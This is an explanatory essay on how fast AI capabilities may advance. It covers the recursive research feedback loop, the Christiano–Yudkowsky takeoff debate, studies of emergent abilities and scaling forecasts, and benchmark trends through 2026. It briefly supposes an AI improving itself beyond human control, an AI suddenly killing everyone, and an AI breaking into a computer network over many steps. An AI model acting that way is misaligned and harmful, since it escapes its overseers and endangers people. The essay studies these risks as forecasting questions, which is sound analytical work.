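AI systems already help people write the programs that train new AI systems. If they come to do most of the research, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. This could lead to explosive growth, unless the research becomes harder more quickly than the AI systems get better at it.

A simple model makes this exact. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems, and let *R* be all the research done on them so far. Suppose that *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*, and that AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to *A*. To double *A*, they must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling will then need 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last, but the systems will be twice as able and do it twice as fast, so it will take 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

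If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. The table gives the results when the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
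| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. That is physically impossible, so something outside the model would have to slow the process down first. With *r* at 0.7, progress would slow down even if AI systems took over every research job in the world.

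The important question is therefore whether *r* is above or below 1. In 2025, Eth and Davidson reviewed evidence from past improvements in AI software and thought that *r* could well be above 1, in which case progress would speed up even if nobody made any more chips. But human researchers made those improvements, and their stock of computers kept growing. If AI researchers have to share a fixed number of computers for their experiments, doubling their ability might speed up the work by much less than a factor of two, an effect the model leaves out.

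The model also assumes that people no longer do any of the research. While they still do some, their slowest tasks limit how fast it can go. If AI did 25% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A company's estimate of how much of its research AI now does therefore doesn't directly measure how much faster the research is going. Research could also speed up suddenly at a late stage, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed.

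AI Impacts has a more general doubt, which is that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and for long enough to take over everything around them. The group would want a specific reason to think this one is exceptional, such as a model based on measured relationships. An estimate of *r* is the right sort of reason, but existing estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

Even a powerful feedback loop could make progress fast without making it sudden, because each step in the model is only slightly faster than the one before. Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height.

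Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimated how long such a process might take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. These times are short partly because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates most other work. He described the probabilities as still changing and not robust, especially the 10%.

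Byrnes gives the feedback loop less weight than Yudkowsky, who has long treated it as central. Byrnes thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at almost everything else, so the dangerous part of the advance would be over before the feedback began.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden advance in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds a real one. That worse version would transform the world before AGI arrived.

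He thinks the real disagreement is about this earlier period, and he proposed an economic test for it, which Christiano also uses in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. A takeoff is "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow only if it lasted decades or centuries, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

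A takeoff that passes Christiano's test could still give people little time to react. A comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests an example in which AI can replace human work and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 units, total output is 200 when AI output also reaches 100, and 400 a year later, which is the first one-year doubling. In the four years before the total reached 200, it would have risen from 101 to 104, 111, 133 and then 200. This is almost exactly a doubling, so the example is roughly on the borderline of a slow takeoff. But the economy would have grown by only 2% in the first of those years and 7% in the second, and two-thirds of the four-year increase would have come in the last.

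Christiano's argument is strongest where many people are already trying hard to improve something. AI Impacts imagines a gun that would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets went slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun might fire far faster bullets than earlier guns, but it would also be far more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. Similarly, if an ability would make AI enormously profitable, we should expect companies to pay for weak and expensive versions of it before they can make good ones.

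Yudkowsky debated Christiano's essay with him online in September 2021. He agreed that every invention has precursors, but denied that they have to come years earlier or have much effect. Fermi's team, he said, had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before they had one that could. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew slightly more slowly. No digital currency released a year before Bitcoin contained 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

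Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would have a large effect on the economy before it became dangerous. Regulators and cautious institutions delay most new products. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination, because testing and approval take far longer than design. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

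Christiano replied that a more capable AI should have a slower predecessor that could do practically the same thing. If one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI to make the whole research community twice as fast, then perhaps to double its speed again in six months, and again in the next three. In the simple model above, no value of *r* is high enough to make each doubling take half as long as the last. His scenario is therefore faster than the top row of the table, though Christiano, the leading defender of continuous progress, would still call it continuous.

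Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano thought it had advanced Go by a few years at most, because individual programmers had written the best earlier programs, while AlphaGo came from a large, rich company. He didn't expect a similar jump with AGI, since by then the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and a newcomer could not easily outspend it.

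Yudkowsky's examples show that an important technology isn't always preceded by a slightly worse version that also mattered, but they don't show how often such a version is missing. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect gradual progress in a crowded field, but it depends on the assumption that the winning method will come from the part of the field where many people are working. Byrnes rejects that assumption because he expects the next method to attract little money or attention until it is almost finished.

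In a 2020 interview, the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments about AI risk for relying on something like a "brain in a box". They tend to involve one machine that goes from being unremarkable to having a full set of human abilities, in a world that otherwise looks much as it did before. Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI systems would gain different abilities at different times, and that people would put each to use as it came. He also noted that progress in AI depends on many kinds of work, which AI would take over one by one, and he saw no obvious moment at which it would start improving itself.

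Language models have developed more as Garfinkel described, with companies selling systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others. This is evidence against language models suddenly going from unremarkable to AGI. It is little evidence against Byrnes, who expects the sudden jump to come from something other than language models.

Both sides have been less certain than their argument suggests. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander was surprised to learn that Christiano, the main spokesman for gradual progress, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

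### Predictions that people could check

Christiano complained in the debate that Yudkowsky kept claiming victories for his view without saying beforehand what it ruled out. The two had trouble finding something to bet on, because they disagreed most about events late in AI's development.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find something to bet on, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had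 the same time limits as the human contestants and no access to tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had, so his views deserve some credit relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's views would have earned much less credit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast one, from 30% to 50%.

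He had also explained that the bet tested little of what they disagreed about. Few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems, so his theory about crowded fields didn't apply, and there was hardly any past trend to extend. The bet mostly tested his intuitions about a subject he had never worked on. The result is also better evidence of how soon AI would reach a certain level than of whether it would get there in a jump.

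Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet on Codex, an OpenAI system that wrote computer programs. Christiano expected it to earn perhaps less than $10 million a year at first, then double its income every year to reach about $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or advanced massively within two. That may have honestly reflected his uncertainty, but it gave Christiano no specific prediction to bet against.

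Christiano expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He will have been wrong if an AI makes the world economy double in a single year without a four-year doubling first. Heavy spending on AI since 2021 is roughly what he predicted, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view. Neither kind of doubling has happened, so the economic test has no result yet. If Yudkowsky's main scenario is right, the result will come too late for anybody to use it.

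## Experiments on predicting new abilities in AI models

Researchers can test a smaller version of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky on existing language models by checking whether the results of small models would have predicted what larger ones can do. These experiments give evidence about whether particular abilities arrive suddenly and whether anyone could have predicted them.

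### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability of *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The error is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and grows as *p* falls. A model's loss is the average of these errors over a large amount of text. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of about 11% would have a loss of 2.2.

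A scaling law predicts how this loss will fall as developers use more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The usual formula is a power law, in which every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the factor were 0.9, a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.7 after one tenfold increase and to 2.43 after another. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe the fit as remarkably close over several orders of magnitude. They think this makes companies more willing to pay for very large models, since a company can calculate the improvement in loss before spending the money.

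A language model's loss is an average over every kind of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic. A model could therefore go from failing at addition to doing it well with hardly any change in its loss.

### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

The clearest example from Ganguli and his colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They found a similar pattern when DeepMind's Gopher took MMLU, a test in 57 subjects with four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%. Versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. But the 280-billion version is more than 40 times larger than those versions, so a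 fairly gradual improvement between them could look like a jump.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. They plotted eight examples from five families of models. In each, scores stayed close to what guessing would produce as models grew, then rose well above that. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA did so at about 10²³.

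Some techniques also worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped it solve mathematical word problems only if it had more than roughly 100 billion parameters.

Results on a test called Word in Context show why it is risky to claim that a method can never do something. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and its makers suggested that its basic design might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much computation, and it did better than guessing, so the problem had been scale rather than design. This doesn't show that Yann LeCun is wrong about language models. In 2022 even PaLM did no better than guessing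 on dozens of other tasks, and Wei and his colleagues accepted that some abilities might never emerge.

OpenAI knew how to lower a neural network's loss, and the network became able to add numbers without anyone having to work out how it should do so. Developers can therefore obtain an ability without knowing how to design it, provided they have a method that produces it as a by-product. Greg Brockman and LeCun disagree about whether any existing method would produce general intelligence this way.

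### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had been improving steadily and that the scoring had hidden it.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, the answer has a *p*¹⁰ chance of earning credit.

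| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

When a model's accuracy on single tokens rises from 50% to 80%, its test score reaches only 11%. A further rise to 95% lifts the score to 60%. Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A short test makes the change look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the model in the top row has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would probably score zero despite having some ability.

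Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3 and closely related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped in the larger models when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

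They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two ways of scoring. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave a point if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers. The researchers also created jumps in image-processing networks. These networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images that a network reproduced to within a set error.

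In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage existed "only" because of how programmers had chosen to measure. The paper is more cautious, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that its calculation relies on a false assumption that mistakes are independent. The researchers could not test several of the models with reported jumps because companies kept them private. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully ruled out emergence.

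The explanation also leaves the forecasting problem partly unsolved. Wei and his colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat. From this they could tell that something was improving, but not how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remained even with a continuous measure, which suggests that scoring doesn't explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared models by loss instead of size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be as good as a larger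 one trained on less.

On eight of the twelve sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored close to chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually. For the two exams among those four, the researchers also plotted the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This continuous measure stayed flat until about the same loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the change.

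*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern for small models that had to recall and continue sequences of numbers. Nearly all sizes gained a given ability at about the same loss, though the smallest model sometimes differed. Different abilities began at different losses, so a developer can't rely on one threshold for all of them. Loss is also a less useful guide to abilities when models differ in more than size. Du and his colleagues kept the training text and model design fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical losses performed quite differently on tasks.

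The strongest evidence of a real jump comes from watching one model as it trains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The probability stayed very small for a long time, then rose abruptly between one saved version of the model and the next. The researchers traced the change to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When they copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier version, it performed as well as the later one.

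This is better evidence than a score curve because it identifies what changed inside the model. But the jump happened over training time in a single model, so a series of finished models of increasing size might not show one. If such abilities arise partly at random, as the title says, the best possible forecast would be a range of dates.

### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Once models score above chance on a task, researchers can often predict how well larger ones will do. OpenAI reported doing this for GPT-4 from models that used a thousandth of its computing power. Predicting when models will first score above chance is much harder, because a series of 25% scores on a four-option test looks the same whether the next model will score 25% or 60%.

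Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information from models that are still guessing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the skill appears in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. The researchers fitted a formula to this pattern:

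loss at which the skill appears = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are numbers estimated from the data. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula using versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked its forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the skill appeared. They then removed the better versions from the data to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold a year.

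| Test | How much more computing power the skill needed than the models behind the forecast | Equivalent warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 times | 6 months |

At the same growth rate, OpenAI's factor of a thousand would give about five years of warning. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives far less, and that people may need longer warnings when the stakes are high. The figures also somewhat overstate how far ahead the method can predict, because they count the earliest successful forecast, even though a later one narrowly failed on GSM8K.

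An error of 0.1 in loss may also correspond to a large difference in model size. The researchers forecast when models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. They calculated that reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, nearly five times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not released a LLaMA 2 model that large.

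This is progress on a problem that looked hopeless, but it works only for skills that someone has already named and collected examples of. The researchers also don't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point, or whether their formula would work for models with a different design.

### Why test scores resist prediction

Schaeffer returned to the subject with Schoelkopf and other colleagues (2024) in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, and the result was less comforting. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a test score, and checked at each stage how closely the result on each question tracked computing power.

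The researchers first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that is their main example, this probability closely tracked computing power for about 90% of questions. Next they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, as a multiple-choice test does. The share of questions with close tracking fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they marked answers only as right or wrong. The other tests followed the same pattern.

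To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a researcher would have to predict the probability it will give each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10%, a tempting wrong one 8%, and the others almost nothing, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 20%, but it has also learned why the wrong one is tempting and gives that 30%. It now gets the question wrong, although its probability for the correct answer has doubled.

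The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the earlier work, but performance on it was still hard to forecast, so a measure can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

Recent attempts to forecast scores have had mixed results:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is among the more optimistic. It reports that on several popular tests the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed.
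- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast other models' scores from their earlier scores and their errors on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard fitted curve. It also worked on families of models it had not been trained on.
- *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) sets a different target. It estimates the upper range of scores that models reach for a given amount of computing power after further training, and examines whether that limit stays stable over time.
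- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives up on predicting exact scores and predicts which of several models will do best. It cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably.

A low average error is useful to a company choosing between training plans, but it is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict rare surprises. A forecaster who was off by 1 point on each of 65 tasks, and by 67 points on the one task with an important jump, would still have an average error of only 2 points.

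*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as still contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump in ability persists when the scoring, the prompt, or the mix of easy and hard questions changes, and whether anyone can find a new mechanism inside the model. Few of the jumps reported in 2022 have passed all of these checks.

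The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make abilities easier to forecast. As an example of a jump in ability, it notes that models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. The improvement came from a change in how people used the models, so a forecast based only on model size or computing power would have missed it.

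### Who can use a smooth curve

The metric critique is a good reason to doubt that a language model's underlying skill jumps whenever its test score does, but it is less useful for preventing surprise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew their smooth curve for addition about three years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. To use such a curve as a warning, someone would have had to choose addition as a skill worth watching, measure it token by token in small models, and know how accurate the tokens had to be before the answers became useful.

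That last requirement is the hardest to meet for a dangerous skill. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 37%. If the first AI can make 100 independent attempts, it has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better still. An observer who knows the exact accuracy per step could therefore still set the alarm at the wrong level, for example by treating 95% as safe, because she doesn't know how many steps a real attack takes or how many attempts the AI will get.

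AGI involves a great many skills, which is a reason to doubt that it would arrive as suddenly as a single skill can. If a thousand skills each appeared abruptly but at different model sizes, the total would still rise fairly steadily. AGI would arrive suddenly only if many skills depended on the same missing ingredient. The four sets of questions on which models began to improve at a loss of 2.2 are at most a weak example of this, because they are closer to two skills than four. Two were exams and two were mathematical word problems, with one of each in English and one in Chinese.

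Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one paradigm, and mostly from models trained only to predict text. Loss on ordinary text doesn't directly measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as LeCun and Steven Byrnes believe, the experiments can't show how fast systems built on it would improve, because every forecasting method described here starts from existing models of the same general kind as those being forecast.

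## What capability measurements show up to 2026

Researchers track AI progress with standard tests called benchmarks. Measures that combine many benchmarks have risen fairly steadily since 2023, though faster since 2024. Scores on some individual benchmarks have gone from almost zero to almost full marks in just over a year.

### One score from many tests

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test, and once good models all get nearly full marks on a test, their scores no longer show which is better. The index uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. A third model's scores on both tests show how much harder the second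 is, so Epoch AI can place the first two models on the same scale.

The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*C* − *D*)/*w*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *w* is the width of the curve. A model should score 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, 73% if it is one width above, and 27% if it is one width below. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

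The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. Statements like "progress doubled" therefore need care, but the order in which the index ranks models is less affected.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

These are Epoch AI's scores for some of the models that set records. Epoch is 90% confident that each interval contains the true value for that model.

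| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
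| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index. A model's score can differ by nearly a point between editions of the index, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty the intervals show.

According to Epoch AI, the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, fitted those three best. This suggests that the pace changed once, around 2024, and was fairly steady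 before and after.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

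A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish them much faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, not on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to estimate horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole series, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR then found a mistake in its fitting and cut recent models' horizons by up to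 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

The straight line on the ECI chart and the exponential curve on the horizon chart show roughly the same trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay from November 2026, Ramez Naam notes a rule of thumb that each doubling of the horizon at 80% success goes with about five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months.

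In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails to estimate it. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

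Even the shorter horizons are uncertain, because METR has to estimate how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. Such an error wouldn't affect how fast horizons double, because it multiplies them all by the same amount, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

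Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in that period required little new ability. This can't explain the doublings since then, which required more improvement.

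### Longer and messier work

METR replaced its strained set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

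Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and much of programming. Benchmarks are also easiest to build from these tasks, so the ECI and METR's older time horizons probably overstate how much AI has improved at intellectual work in general.

Naam thinks the overstatement is very large. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' work, he estimates that AI completes tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam's 16-minute estimate also includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

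Progress in OpenAI's figures looks faster at a lower standard of success, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Its agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. Both can be true if AI's ability to do long tasks some of the time is improving faster than its ability to do short ones reliably. People need that reliability if they want to hand over a job completely.

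### Two abrupt records

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026. The best of the leading models then, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three scores come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, so performance on the same test rose by 62 percentage points in less than six months. Astra also scored 99.9% in a different set-up, which preserves a model's reasoning between steps. Comparing that score with the 0.50% from March would combine the gain from a better model with the gain from better software around it.

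FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, but on a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch had published that version in June 2026 after dealing with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

The correction can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so faulty that no model could get credit for them, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have solved about 9% of the sound problems, far below 97.6%.

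A single test can also overstate a model's ability. In the tables where OpenAI reported these results, Astra came fourth on a combined index from Artificial Analysis and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities, which might have appeared in its training data. A later model's gains were also uneven. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance jobs, where no other listed model exceeded 21.3%. On a test of reading charts, the model scored 73.4% and the runner-up 72.5%.

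### Steady ability and sudden scores

Because the ECI is based on a logistic curve, a benchmark score can rise sharply while ability grows at a constant rate. An invented example is a benchmark with a width of 3 points, with ability rising by 15 ECI points a year.

A model scores 5% when its ability is 3 × ln 19, or 8.8 points, below the benchmark's difficulty, and 95% when it is 8.8 points above. At 15 points a year, ability would rise the 17.7 points between those levels in 17.7 ÷ 15 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months. The score would reach 19% after three and a half months, 50% after seven and 81% after ten and a half. In the year before it reached 5%, the score would have risen from under 0.1%, which on a test of 43 problems is the difference between no correct answers and two. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can make a curve even steeper.

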